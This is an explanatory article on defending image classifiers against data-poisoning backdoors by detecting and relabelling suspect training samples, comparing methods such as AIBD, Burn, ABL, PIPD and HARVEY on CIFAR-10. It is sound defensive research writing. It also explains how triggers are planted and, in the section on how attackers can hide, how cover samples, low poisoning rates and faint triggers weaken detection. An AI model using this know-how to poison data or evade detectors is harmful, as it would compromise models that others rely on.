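# Removing backdoors by correcting the labels of suspect training samples

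## How a backdoor enters through the training labels

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model give an answer an attacker chose in advance when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model works as its developers expect on ordinary inputs. Attackers usually plant backdoors in image classifiers by tampering with a small part of the training data. A developer who suspects tampering can try to repair the model by label correction, which means finding the suspect images, replacing each label with an estimate of what the image really shows, and retraining the model.

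*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early demonstration of a backdoor in a classifier of American road signs. Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Training on labelled images

The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 for each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), and 10,000 for testing. Each image x has a label y. The classifier is a neural network f with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights θ. It gives each image a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

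The network's layers turn an image into class scores. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The results are that layer's activations. The vector of activations just before the last layer is the image's representation. The last layer only weighs the entries of this vector, so two images with nearly the same representation will usually get the same class, even if their pixels are very different.

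Training needs a loss function L, which is large when the network gives the labelled class a low score. The training algorithm looks for the weights that make the total loss over all images as small as possible:

θ* = arg min Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Training uses gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss formula contains the label but has no term for what the photograph shows, so if a picture of a horse is labeled "airplane", each step pushes the network towards answering "airplane" for it.

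### Stamping the trigger and changing the label

Attackers can reach the training data because developers rarely make it themselves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes datasets collected from anonymous and unverified web sources, where an outsider can post corrupted files and wait for a crawler to collect them. According to *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), scraping exposes images and labels to an adversary, while outsourced annotation exposes only the labels.

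Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify triggered images as airplanes, which makes airplane the target class. The attacker takes 5,000 training images from the other nine classes, about 556 from each, adds the same small white square to the corner of every one, and changes their labels to "airplane". These images are the poisoned samples. A poisoned horse image still has horse as its true class. This is a dirty-label attack because the labels are changed, whereas in a clean-label attack the triggered images keep their correct labels. The network trained on the whole set is the infected model.

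The poisoning rate is 10%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) also defines a poisoning rate within each class. For the "airplane" class that rate is 50%, because half of the 10,000 images now labelled "airplane" are poisoned.

Guo and colleagues write the infected model's training loss as two sums, one over the clean images and one over the poisoned ones. Recognising objects makes the first sum small but not the second, because horses, ships and frogs are all labelled "airplane" in the 5,000 poisoned images. These images all contain the square, and every training image with the square is labelled "airplane", so a network can lower the loss on all of them by detecting the square and raising the airplane score. The clean images have no square, so the detector doesn't increase the first sum. In their experiments on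 handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues ensured that clean images lacked the trigger by placing it in a corner that is dark in every unaltered image.

The square is therefore a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the true class. It is also easy to learn, because a fixed pattern in a fixed place is much simpler to detect than a horse in all its poses. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) bases its defence on the assumption that a shortcut branch of the network will absorb the poisoned samples early in training.

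Some of this is visible inside the network. In the digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded to the trigger and apparently did nothing else. The road-sign classifier had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. The attacker in Gu and colleagues' work also controlled the training, and sometimes changed its settings to make it converge, so had more power than the attacker in the CIFAR-10 case. In *Burn*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who controls only the data. In the example they show, the trigger moved an image's representation well away from where its content alone would place it. The representations with and without the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same direction.

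### Six attacks that recur

Most repairs face the same handful of attacks in testing:

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on the image, as in the running case.
- Blend mixes a pattern faintly into the image, and in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) 115 such training images were enough for the attack to succeed more than 97% of the time.
- SIG adds a faint wave of lighter and darker stripes, and *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) lists it among the clean-label attacks.
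- WaNet warps the image very slightly and adds no pattern at all, which makes it hard to spot by eye or with many automated detectors, according to Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*.
- Trojan uses a trigger that the attacker has optimised to drive chosen neurons to their highest activation.
- Dynamic trains a second network to generate a different trigger for every image, so a defender who looks for one universal pattern will not find it.

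### Measuring the attack and the search

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class when they measure ASR. For CIFAR-10, where the target class is airplane, they add the trigger only to the 9,000 test images of other classes. If the test included all ten classes, even a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%, because it would correctly classify the triggered airplanes as airplanes. The formula printed by Abbasi and colleagues uses the whole test set.

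An infected model can be nearly as accurate as a clean one. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, once for each of the six attacks. Without poison, the network reached an ACC of 88.28%. The infected models reached between 85.75% (SIG) and 87.48% (Trojan), and their ASR ranged from 98.43% (BadNets) to 100%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen a loss of about one to three points and probably blamed something else.

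Two more rates describe the search for poisoned samples. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that the search flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake. Even a low FPR can flag many clean images because they far outnumber the poisoned ones. In the running case, a search with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 1% would catch 4,900 poisoned images, miss 100, and wrongly flag 450 clean ones.

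### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation, usually too faint to notice, that changes a model's prediction. Attackers make these images to fool trained models, without needing to tamper with the training data. Label correction uses adversarial examples as a probe.

Yin and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues published in 2018. It repeats one update:

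xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(xₖ; θ), y ) ) )

- xₖ is the image after k steps, and x₀ is the original.
- f is the model and θ its weights, which stay fixed throughout.
- y is the image's given label.
- L is the loss, high when the model gives y a low score.
- ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels: how the loss would change with each of them.
- sign keeps only the direction of that change, up or down, for each pixel.
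- α is the step size, for Yin and colleagues 1/255, one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.
- Π is the projection, which pulls the image back whenever it has strayed more than a set distance ε from the original.

PGD keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. Yin and colleagues' printed formula takes the gradient at the original image, which would make every step the same, but the standard method recomputes the gradient at each step, as above. The loop can stop as soon as the prediction changes, and the newly predicted class is the adversarial label.

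For a clean image of a horse, that label is some class other than "horse". For a horse image with the square on it, the infected model first predicts "airplane", and moving it away from that prediction may well return it to "horse". Two methods from 2025, AIBD (Yin and colleagues' defence) and Burn, use this tendency to correct labels.

### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this setting has the poisoned dataset and full control over training, including the architecture, the procedure and the number of attempts. According to Su and colleagues, the defender cannot audit how the data was collected and does not know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate. A defender with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would not know whether 5,000, 500 or none of them were poisoned.

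Computing an ASR requires the trigger, and computing a TPR or an FPR requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Researchers know both because they planted the backdoor themselves. Yin and colleagues concede that a defender cannot obtain the ASR, so their method has to rely on accuracy alone. A low ASR in a published table is therefore evidence about a method, but defenders cannot measure the ASR of their own models.

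*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* frames training-time defence as selecting the poisoned samples and then handling them properly. The simplest way to handle them is to delete them, but this discards the image along with the label, even for clean samples flagged by mistake. Any poisoned sample that the search missed stays in the data.

A defender can also discard the labels and train the network on the images alone. Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD) does this for most of the dataset.

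A harsher option is to train the model against the suspect samples. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) runs gradient ascent on them, changing the weights to raise the loss on their given labels. The risk is that some suspects are clean, since ABL always picks 1% of the samples, even when no one has poisoned the data. When Yin and colleagues ran it on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.84%, compared with 88.28% for ordinary training.

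*Poison as a Cure* (2019) relabels the filtered samples with the class they came from, arguing that this helps the model unlearn the link between trigger and target and needs no extra computation. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) predicts new labels in representation space, for instance from a sample's nearest neighbours, and applies them only where the confidence is high.

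Correctly relabelling a poisoned sample, unlike deleting it, gives the network a counterexample to the shortcut, such as a horse with a square on it labelled "horse". If the defender relabels all 5,000 poisoned samples correctly, the square appears about equally often with nine labels and never with "airplane". *Mellivora Capensis* reports that adding relabelling to one defence raised average ACC across eight attacks from 84.29% to 86.65% and lowered average ASR from 0.33% to 0.03%. The accuracy gain may simply come from having more usable images, which is also the paper's explanation. However, a new label can be wrong, and a frog relabelled "cat" teaches the network something false about cats, which deleting the frog would not do.

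### Two tests of a repair

A repair has to remove the shortcut, but the ASR measures only the network's output. A network could still detect the square even if its last layers no longer act on it. Gu and colleagues found something similar when they reused their infected road-sign network for Swedish signs. They retrained the upper, fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images and kept the convolutional layers below. The neurons that had responded to the trigger still did, and accuracy was 61.6% on triggered images, compared with 74.9% on clean ones. *Backdoor Defense via Boundary Reconstruction* names residual shortcuts as one reason an attacker can plant a similar backdoor again in a repaired model. To address the same concern, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds to the usual metrics a measure of how much of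 the backdoor remains in the network's internal features.

A repair must also preserve accuracy on each real class, which ACC measures poorly because it is an average. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes aggregate clean utility from the preservation of benign performance in its subtitle. On CIFAR-10, a model could lose ten points of accuracy on cats alone and only one point of ACC. The road-sign experiments showed a similar effect, though the attack caused the damage, not a repair. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. On speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 88.3%.

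## Finding the samples to relabel

Label correction starts from a list of suspect samples. In the running example, the correct list contains the 5,000 images with the white square and none of the other 45,000. AIBD and Burn both rely on the infected model's prediction being harder to change for an image with the trigger than for one without it.

### Counting the steps of an attack

AIBD begins by training the infected model. Yin and colleagues then run PGD on every training image and record the adversarial label and k, the number of steps taken to reach it. They use k to decide whether to treat the image as a suspect and replace its label with the adversarial one.

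The number of steps roughly measures how far an image must move to change class. Each PGD step moves a pixel by at most 1/255, so an image that changes class after three steps has no pixel more than 3/255 from its original value. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Yin and colleagues found that poisoned images needed more steps than clean ones under all six attacks. They attribute this to the strong link between trigger and target class, which makes poisoned images very easy for the infected model to classify, so changing the prediction takes more perturbation.

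A fixed threshold on k would not work, because typical counts differ between attacks. Dynamic, Trojan and WaNet images took more steps than BadNets and Blend images. Some poisoned images also change class after only a few steps. AIBD therefore ranks the images, after first adjusting each count:

k′ = (1 − σ(g)) · k

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Poisoned images usually have small gradients because the infected model fits them well. The printed formula uses the whole gradient, which has one entry per pixel, but the calculation requires a single number, so g probably means the gradient's overall size.

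Suppose a poisoned image has k = 12 and g = 0.1, and a clean one has k = 4 and g = 2. Their adjusted counts are 5.7 and 0.48, which raises the ratio between them from three to one to about twelve to one. The factor is always below 1, so it lowers every count, but it lowers those of clean images by a larger proportion. Yin and colleagues write that the adjustment makes the counts of poisoned images larger, which is incorrect, but the effect on the ranking is the same.

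### Choosing how many to flag

AIBD flags the fraction q of images with the highest adjusted counts. Ideally q would equal the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know. AIBD starts with q at 20%, because poisoning rates are usually lower than that, according to *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024). It gives the flagged images their adversarial labels, trains a model on the result and compares its accuracy with the infected model's. If the accuracy is clearly lower, AIBD tries 18%, then 16%, and so on down to 2%, and stops at the first q for which the two accuracies are close.

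This works because flagging too many images damages accuracy. In the running case, q = 20% flags 10,000 images, and at least 5,000 of them are clean. Nearly all of these clean images get a wrong label, because PGD has pushed them out of their own class. Setting q to 12% flags at least 1,000 clean images, and setting it to 10% might flag no clean images.

When q is below 10%, accuracy stays level, but some poisoned images keep the label "airplane" and the attack success rate (ASR) rises. Yin and colleagues observed both effects when they varied q between 18% and 8% on data that was 10% poisoned. The differences in accuracy appeared within five epochs (passes through the training data), so each attempt can be short.

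Accuracy therefore warns the defender about flagging too many images but not about flagging too few, which is why the search has to come down from above. The rule leaves several things open:

- Yin and colleagues do not put a number on "close". Their prose also gives a slightly different rule from their algorithm, namely to take the largest q at which accuracy has levelled off.
- The defender needs correctly labelled images to measure accuracy. In a held-out part of the poisoned dataset, one image in ten would have the square and the label "airplane", and a perfectly repaired model would get all of those "wrong".
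- The steps are coarse. With 5% poison, q = 6% flags at least 500 clean images and q = 4% misses at least 500 poisoned ones.
- The search never goes below 2%, so even an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 would have 1,000 images relabelled. The cost there was modest: accuracy was 87.26%, about one point below ordinary training.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Burn replaces the step count with a direct estimate of distance. For a linear classifier with two classes, the estimate is exact. The classifier computes w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign of the result, so the decision boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0. The smallest change that takes an image x₀ to the boundary has length

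d(x₀) = |w·x₀ + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x₀ = (3, 4), the score is 20, the length of w is 5 and the distance is 4. A high score alone doesn't mean a large distance, because multiplying w and b by ten would multiply the score by ten and leave the boundary where it was.

With more classes, each rival class k has its own boundary with the predicted class p:

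dₖ(x₀) = |fₖ(x₀) − fₚ(x₀)| / ‖wₖ − wₚ‖

The rival class with the smallest dₖ has the nearest boundary. A deep network has no single weight vector for each class, so Burn uses the gradients of the class scores in place of wₖ and wₚ. It finds the nearest boundary under this approximation, moves the image towards it, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the prediction changes. The length of the total perturbation is the image's boundary distance.

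Su and colleagues averaged this distance over 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned samples for each attack. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. One of their seven attacks, SSBA, hides a different faint pattern in each image.

| Samples | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.571 | 0.261 | 0.472 |
| SSBA | 0.858 | 0.631 | 3.922 |
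| Dynamic | 1.047 | 0.877 | 1.907 |
| BadNets | 1.116 | 0.795 | 2.417 |
| Blend | 1.227 | 0.913 | 3.391 |
| TrojanNN | 2.812 | 2.650 | 4.588 |

Every attack increased the average distance from the boundary. On CIFAR-10, TrojanNN images were on average almost five times as far from it as clean ones, but SSBA images were only one and a half times as far. These averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, and with a gap as small as SSBA's, many clean images could be farther from the boundary than many poisoned ones. Su and colleagues report that distance separates clean and poisoned images well on CIFAR-100, but all seven attacks produced larger ratios there than on CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 would have been the harder test.

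Burn deals with the overlap by flagging very few samples. It starts with the most distant 0.5%, or 250 images in the running case, gives them their adversarial labels and fine-tunes the model on them. It also keeps a frozen copy of the infected model, which makes a second score possible, the prediction divergence:

PD(x) = 1 − cos( f(x; θ₀), f(x; θₜ) )

The cosine measures how similar the outputs of the infected model θ₀ are to those of the partly repaired model θₜ. If the first round has weakened the shortcut, the outputs should differ for images with the square and remain similar for ordinary images of horses and ships.

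From then on, Burn ranks all samples by a weighted sum of the two scores, with the boundary distance divided by the largest distance in the dataset. Over 20 rounds, the weight on divergence rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the flagged share from 0.5% to 1%. Burn also takes a trusted set, which grows from 2.5% to 5%, from the bottom of the ranking and fine-tunes only on the flagged and trusted samples. It doesn't need to find every poisoned image, because the thousands ranked in between are left out of the fine-tuning.

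The method needs the first 250 samples to be mostly poisoned. If they were mostly clean, fine-tuning would change the model's answers on clean images, and the divergence score would then pick out more clean images. Su and colleagues list this dependence on accurate detection as a limitation. The share of samples flagged also matters. Against BadNets on CIFAR-100, halving it raised the ASR from 2.52% to 5.78%, while doubling it lowered the ASR only to 2.28% and reduced accuracy by 1.6 points.

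### Ranking by training loss

A shortcut is easy to learn, so poisoned samples also stand out during training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tracked the loss on clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images under nine attacks. The loss on poisoned images fell much faster under all nine and was almost zero after two epochs under six of them.

Simply taking the samples with the lowest loss doesn't work well, because the loss on many clean images also becomes low after some twenty epochs. ABL therefore changes the training loss ℓ of each sample to

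sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

with γ = 0.5. While a sample's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it up again. For the standard cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label, 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61%. Clean samples hover around that level, while the loss on poisoned samples falls too fast for the correction to hold it there. After 20 epochs ABL flags the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.

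Li and colleagues found that precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was poor with γ = 0 but not sensitive to the exact value of γ above that. But Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, describe γ as sensitive to the attack. When they ran ABL for comparison, they tried six values and kept the one that gave the best defence. A defender who cannot measure the ASR could not choose γ that way.

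PIPD, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses ABL's ranking only as a starting point. It takes the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as poisoned seeds and the 20% with the highest loss as clean seeds, then compares their activations in each channel of the network (the output of one learned filter). A channel gets a high score if at least one poisoned seed activates it far more strongly than clean seeds do:

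d = (largest activation among poisoned seeds) − (μ + 3s)

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the activation among the clean seeds. PIPD selects the highest-scoring channels in each layer, adds up their activations for every image in the dataset, and splits the images into a high and a low group by their totals. It then adds the low group to the clean seeds, which improves the estimates of μ and s. PIPD runs this procedure eight times in total.

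In a test against Blend with 20% poison, repeating the pass cut the trained model's ASR from 98.73% after one pass to 50.46% after two and 0.72% after three. Using the largest activation lets the method tolerate clean images in the poisoned seed set, since one triggered image can be enough to reveal a channel. When Chen and colleagues filled 80% of that set with clean images, PIPD still found every BadNets sample and flagged no clean ones.

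HARVEY, by Zhao and Wressnegger, trains a model to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible and uses it to detect poisoned samples. It first trains an ordinary model and selects the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, which contains most of the poisoned samples. A new model then trains on these suspects for ten epochs and unlearns the samples that look clean for one epoch. After each of 20 such rounds, HARVEY splits the dataset again and keeps the half of the suspects with the lowest loss for the next round. The model becomes very good at recognising the trigger but bad at recognising animals and vehicles.

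HARVEY splits the data by reverse cross-entropy, which for a sample with label y reduces to C · (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to y and C is a constant. The threshold is C/2, so a sample is suspect when the model gives its label a probability above one half. Ordinary cross-entropy, −log p, would rank the samples in the same order, but reverse cross-entropy has a fixed range, so its midpoint can serve as the threshold when the defender has no poisoned examples to calibrate one.

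A model this biased towards the trigger also tends to predict the target class for clean images of that class, so most ordinary airplanes in the running example would remain among the suspect samples. HARVEY removes many of them using the model from the first round, which can still recognize real objects to some extent.

### Detection rates and what they amount to

Yin and colleagues report these rates for AIBD and for isolation by loss, as in ABL, on CIFAR-10:

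| Attack | AIBD TPR | AIBD FPR | ABL TPR | ABL FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.66% | 1.40% | 94.76% | 0.68% |
| Blend | 97.26% | 1.12% | 87.68% | 0.64% |
| SIG | 98.70% | 1.70% | 90.60% | 0.49% |
| Dynamic | 99.62% | 1.22% | 93.00% | 1.42% |
| Trojan | 99.49% | 1.30% | 88.44% | 2.18% |
| Average | 98.35% | 1.35% | 90.90% | 1.08% |

In the running case, AIBD at its average rates would catch about 4,918 poisoned images, miss 82 and flag 608 clean ones. About 89% of the flagged images would be poisoned, so roughly one in nine relabeled images would already have had the correct label.

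These counts don't fit the published algorithm. They add up to about 5,525 flagged images, or 11.05% of the dataset, but the search can flag only 10% (5,000 images) or 12% (6,000). Averaging over attacks doesn't explain the difference, because the totals for individual attacks also fall between those two values, from 10.7% to 11.4%.

Yin and colleagues do not state the poisoning rate for the table, so it may not be 10%. At 5%, the same averages give 2,459 poisoned samples caught, 41 missed and 641 clean samples flagged by mistake. The 3,100 flagged samples are 6.2% of the dataset, which is closer to one of the search's steps but still does not match it. The table may come from a finer search than the one in the algorithm, and the counts are best treated as approximate.

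The comparison with ABL has a related problem. The rates for ABL and the other three methods in the table exactly match those that Chen and colleagues had published a year earlier. Chen and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, except in clean-label attacks. The rates for DBD also suggest 5% poisoning. DBD always treats half of the dataset as suspect, and against Blend it flagged 99.44% of the poisoned samples and 47.39% of the clean ones. Together, these samples make up half of the dataset only if about 5% of it is poisoned.

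If Yin and colleagues measured AIBD at a 10% poisoning rate, as in their main experiments, the table compares methods on different datasets. ABL must also have flagged much more than its standard 1% of the dataset to reach a TPR of 90.90%, because flagging 1% of a dataset that contains 5% poison catches at most a fifth of the poison.

The table also leaves out PIPD. Chen and colleagues tested it on the same five attacks and reported a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% on each. Over seven attacks, its TPR averaged 99.95% and its FPR 0.06%. On these numbers, PIPD is clearly a better detector than AIBD, although no independent comparison of the two confirms this.

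HARVEY, by contrast, catches nearly all the poisoned images but also flags many clean ones. With 10% poison and ResNet-18, Zhao and Wressnegger measured an average TPR of 99.71% and an average precision of 65.96%. In the running case, that means about 14 poisoned images missed and roughly 2,600 clean ones flagged. HARVEY discards the images it flags, so each false positive removes one clean image from the training set. Average accuracy was 93.56%, compared with 93.73% without any defence. If a defender relabelled the flagged images instead, about a third of the new labels would go to clean images.

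Missed samples matter more for a method that deletes suspect samples than for one that relabels them. According to Li and colleagues, the Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned samples, so the 82 that AIBD misses might be enough to plant a backdoor if the other poisoned samples were deleted. In AIBD's training set, however, those 82 compete with 4,918 images that contain the same trigger but mostly no longer have the target label.

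### How attackers can hide

All of these tests rely on an unusually strong link between the trigger and the target class. An attacker can weaken that link, for example by adding cover samples, which are images that contain the trigger but keep their correct label. In the running case, the attacker might put the square on another 1,000 images without changing their labels. The square would then no longer predict "airplane" perfectly, and the network would have to learn something more complicated than detecting the square.

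A-Patch, which Qi and colleagues published in 2023, uses cover samples with a patch trigger. Chen and colleagues found that its attack success rate was 96.46% without a defence. ABL reduced the rate to 4.77%, compared with 1.11% for BadNets. PIPD reduced it to 1.19%, the highest rate among the nine attacks tested against PIPD.

The original WaNet attack also includes cover samples, which are images with a random warp and an unchanged label, and Zhao and Wressnegger kept them. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, ABL reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.37% but that of WaNet only to 55.81%. D-ST, which looks for samples that are unusually sensitive to image transformations, caught 99.98% of the BadNets samples but only 23.62% of the WaNet samples. HARVEY caught 98.54% of the WaNet samples, its lowest rate for any attack in that setting. The cover samples may not fully explain these results, because WaNet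 also uses a different trigger from BadNets. Of AIBD's six attacks, only WaNet is missing from the table of detection rates.

Attackers can also poison fewer images. Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks still had an ASR of nearly 100% when they poisoned only 0.5% of CIFAR-10, or 250 images. AIBD flags at least 1,000 images, so at least 750 of its suspects would be clean. Yin and colleagues tested poisoning rates down to 1% and found that ASR after repair was higher at 1%. They attribute this to a weaker backdoor, which makes poisoned samples harder to tell from clean ones. At a rate of 0.5%, Burn's first 250 suspects could in principle all be poisoned, but with only 100 poisoned images, at least 150 of those suspects would be clean.

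The third option is a fainter trigger. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack, because a trigger has to be easy to learn in order to work, and stronger attacks are therefore easier to detect. Their own results suggest that the attack can remain strong. SIG was one of the three attacks whose loss fell more slowly, yet it had an ASR of 99.46%.

Zhao and Wressnegger suspect that Blend and SIG are hard to isolate because these triggers merge with the background and resemble patterns in clean photographs. Even with Blend at only 10% opacity, they measured an attack success rate of 99.61% for a ResNet-18 on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. ABL reduced the rate to 97.70%, while HARVEY reduced it to zero.

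An attacker who knows about the distance tests could choose triggers that leave poisoned images close to the boundary. Yin and colleagues and Su and colleagues experimented only with attacks from 2021 or earlier, before either test existed, so none was designed to evade these tests.

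## Choosing the replacement label

After finding the suspects, the defender must decide what to do with their labels. AIBD and Burn give each suspect its adversarial label. Other methods take a label from another source, train without a label, or train the network against the old label. A relabeling rule can be judged by how many suspects it returns to their true class and by how many it removes from the target class, whether or not their new labels are correct.

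### Three scores for one horse

Suppose a classifier has three classes, airplane, horse and deer, and the attacker's target class is airplane. For one photograph of a horse, the infected model gives horse a score of 6, deer 4 and airplane 1. Deer comes second because deer and horses look alike. The white square adds 10 to the airplane score and, in this simplified case, doesn't change the other two.

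| Image | Airplane | Horse | Deer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse without the square | 1 | 6 | 4 | horse |
| Horse with the square | 11 | 6 | 4 | airplane |
| Horse with the square, after six steps | 5 | 6 | 4 | horse |

PGD raises the loss on the label "airplane", mainly by lowering the airplane score. Most of that score comes from the square, so the most effective changes make the square harder to detect. If each step lowers the airplane score by 1 and changes nothing else, it falls to 5 after six steps. The horse score is still 6, so the adversarial label is "horse", the true class.

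Yin and colleagues offer a similar explanation as speculation. They suggest that an infected model contains "backdoor neurons" that respond to the trigger, and that when a perturbation changes the prediction, these neurons no longer determine it and the model relies more on the rest of the image. Consistent with this, the perturbation in the example from Su and colleagues raised the cosine similarity between the representations of a triggered image and its clean version from 0.52 to 0.88.

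The gradient also favours the class in second place. Write zₖ for the score of class k, pₖ for its probability and t for the target class. For the standard cross-entropy loss on the label t, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓL = Σ pₖ · (∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓzₜ), summed over all classes k other than t

Each term pushes the image away from the target class and towards one rival, with a weight equal to that rival's probability. For the horse with the square, the scores 11, 6 and 4 give probabilities of about 99.2% for airplane, 0.67% for horse and 0.09% for deer, so the push towards horse has about seven times the weight of the push towards deer. PGD then keeps only the sign of the change for each pixel, so the step follows these weights only roughly.

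The same procedure gives "deer" for the horse without the square. An adversarial label always differs from the model's first prediction, so it can only be correct when that prediction was wrong.

This is why Burn takes its adversarial labels from the frozen infected model in every round, even though it fine-tunes a separate copy. Once the repaired copy classifies the stamped horse as a horse, a perturbation computed on that copy would push the image towards "deer".

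### When a similar class wins

In the example, the airplane score leads horse by 5 and deer by 7. Horse wins if the perturbation only lowers the airplane score, but it can also raise another class's score. Suppose each step lowers airplane by 1 and raises deer by 0.8, perhaps because faint changes around the head resemble antlers. After four steps, airplane is at 7, horse at 6 and deer at 7.2, so the adversarial label is "deer". With these numbers, deer wins whenever each step adds more than 0.4 to its score.

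Burn's distance formula divides the gap between two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. With this formula, a lower-scoring class can also have the nearer boundary. Suppose airplane scores 5 above horse and 7 above deer, and the length is 10 for airplane and horse and 16 for airplane and deer. The horse boundary is then 5/10 = 0.50 away and the deer boundary is 7/16 = 0.44 away, so the deer boundary is nearer although deer has the lower score.

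The model would misclassify some images even without the trigger. If it scored the unstamped photograph 6 for deer and 4 for horse, cancelling the square's effect perfectly would still produce "deer". The infected model has never seen the poisoned horses labelled "horse", so it probably recognises them about as well as new test images. The infected models in Yin and colleagues' experiments classified about 87% of untriggered test images correctly. That is a rough upper limit on the accuracy of any rule that only undoes the trigger's effect.

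### How often the true class comes back

Yin and colleagues report that under all six attacks on CIFAR-10, at least 40% of the perturbed poisoned images return to their true class. In the running case, at least 2,000 of the 5,000 poisoned images would get the right label and up to 3,000 would get a wrong one. Choosing at random among the nine classes other than airplane would be right about 11% of the time, so the adversarial label carries information about the image. The same paper says that poisoned images are "highly likely" to return to their true labels, which is a much stronger claim than 40% supports, though the two may be compatible because 40% is a minimum and the average may be much higher.

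To get their figure for SIG, Yin and colleagues probably used its striped trigger with false labels. SIG is usually a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images show the target class. An infected model would predict that class, and the adversarial label would have to differ from it, so hardly any of the images could end up with their true label. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 without changing labels would also require all 5,000 images of the target class.

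In their paper on Burn, Su and colleagues plot the adversarial labels of 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images against the correct ones. They write that the labels "predominantly" revert to the original class, whatever the trigger or target class, but give no percentage in the text.

There is also evidence that the true class often scores second even before any perturbation. *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets poison, and the model's two highest-scoring classes included the true class for more than 80% of triggered images. This share is slightly inflated because the triggered images apparently include some that really show the target class. (The model assigned 97.89% of the images to the target class and classified 11.73% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%.) If a tenth of the images showed the target class, the share for the rest would be at least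 about 78%.

A defender could therefore skip the perturbation and use the second-highest class as the label. Huo and Wolter's figure is higher than Yin and colleagues' 40%, but it covers one attack, while the 40% is the minimum across six, so comparing them can't establish which rule is better. AIBD has to run PGD anyway to find its suspects, so its adversarial labels require no extra computation. Yin and colleagues didn't include the second-highest class in their comparison of labelling rules, although including it would be the natural way to test whether the perturbation improves the label.

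### Labels from other sources

Some attackers stamp images from only one class, called the source class. In *Poison as a Cure*, for example, the attacker takes 10% of the images of one class, such as 500 ships, and labels them as another, such as frogs. A defender who can identify the source class can give every poisoned sample its correct label. Activation Clustering, a detection method from 2018, relabels suspect samples this way.

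The defence finds the source class by trying every candidate label on the suspect images and computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If a trigger makes the model classify a ship as a frog, changing the trigger is the quickest way to move the prediction back to "ship", so the gradient for the label "ship" is concentrated on the trigger. The class with the strongest trigger signal was the source class in all 18 experiments, which covered nine pairs of classes and two kinds of trigger. The full repair raised accuracy on source-class images with the trigger from under 17% to between 81.4% and 98.2%. The repair also added an extracted trigger signal to images of other classes, so the improvement can't be attributed to relabelling alone.

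This rule would fail in the running case. The poisoned images come from nine classes in nearly equal numbers, so any single label would be right for only about 556 of the 5,000, which is no better than choosing randomly among those classes.

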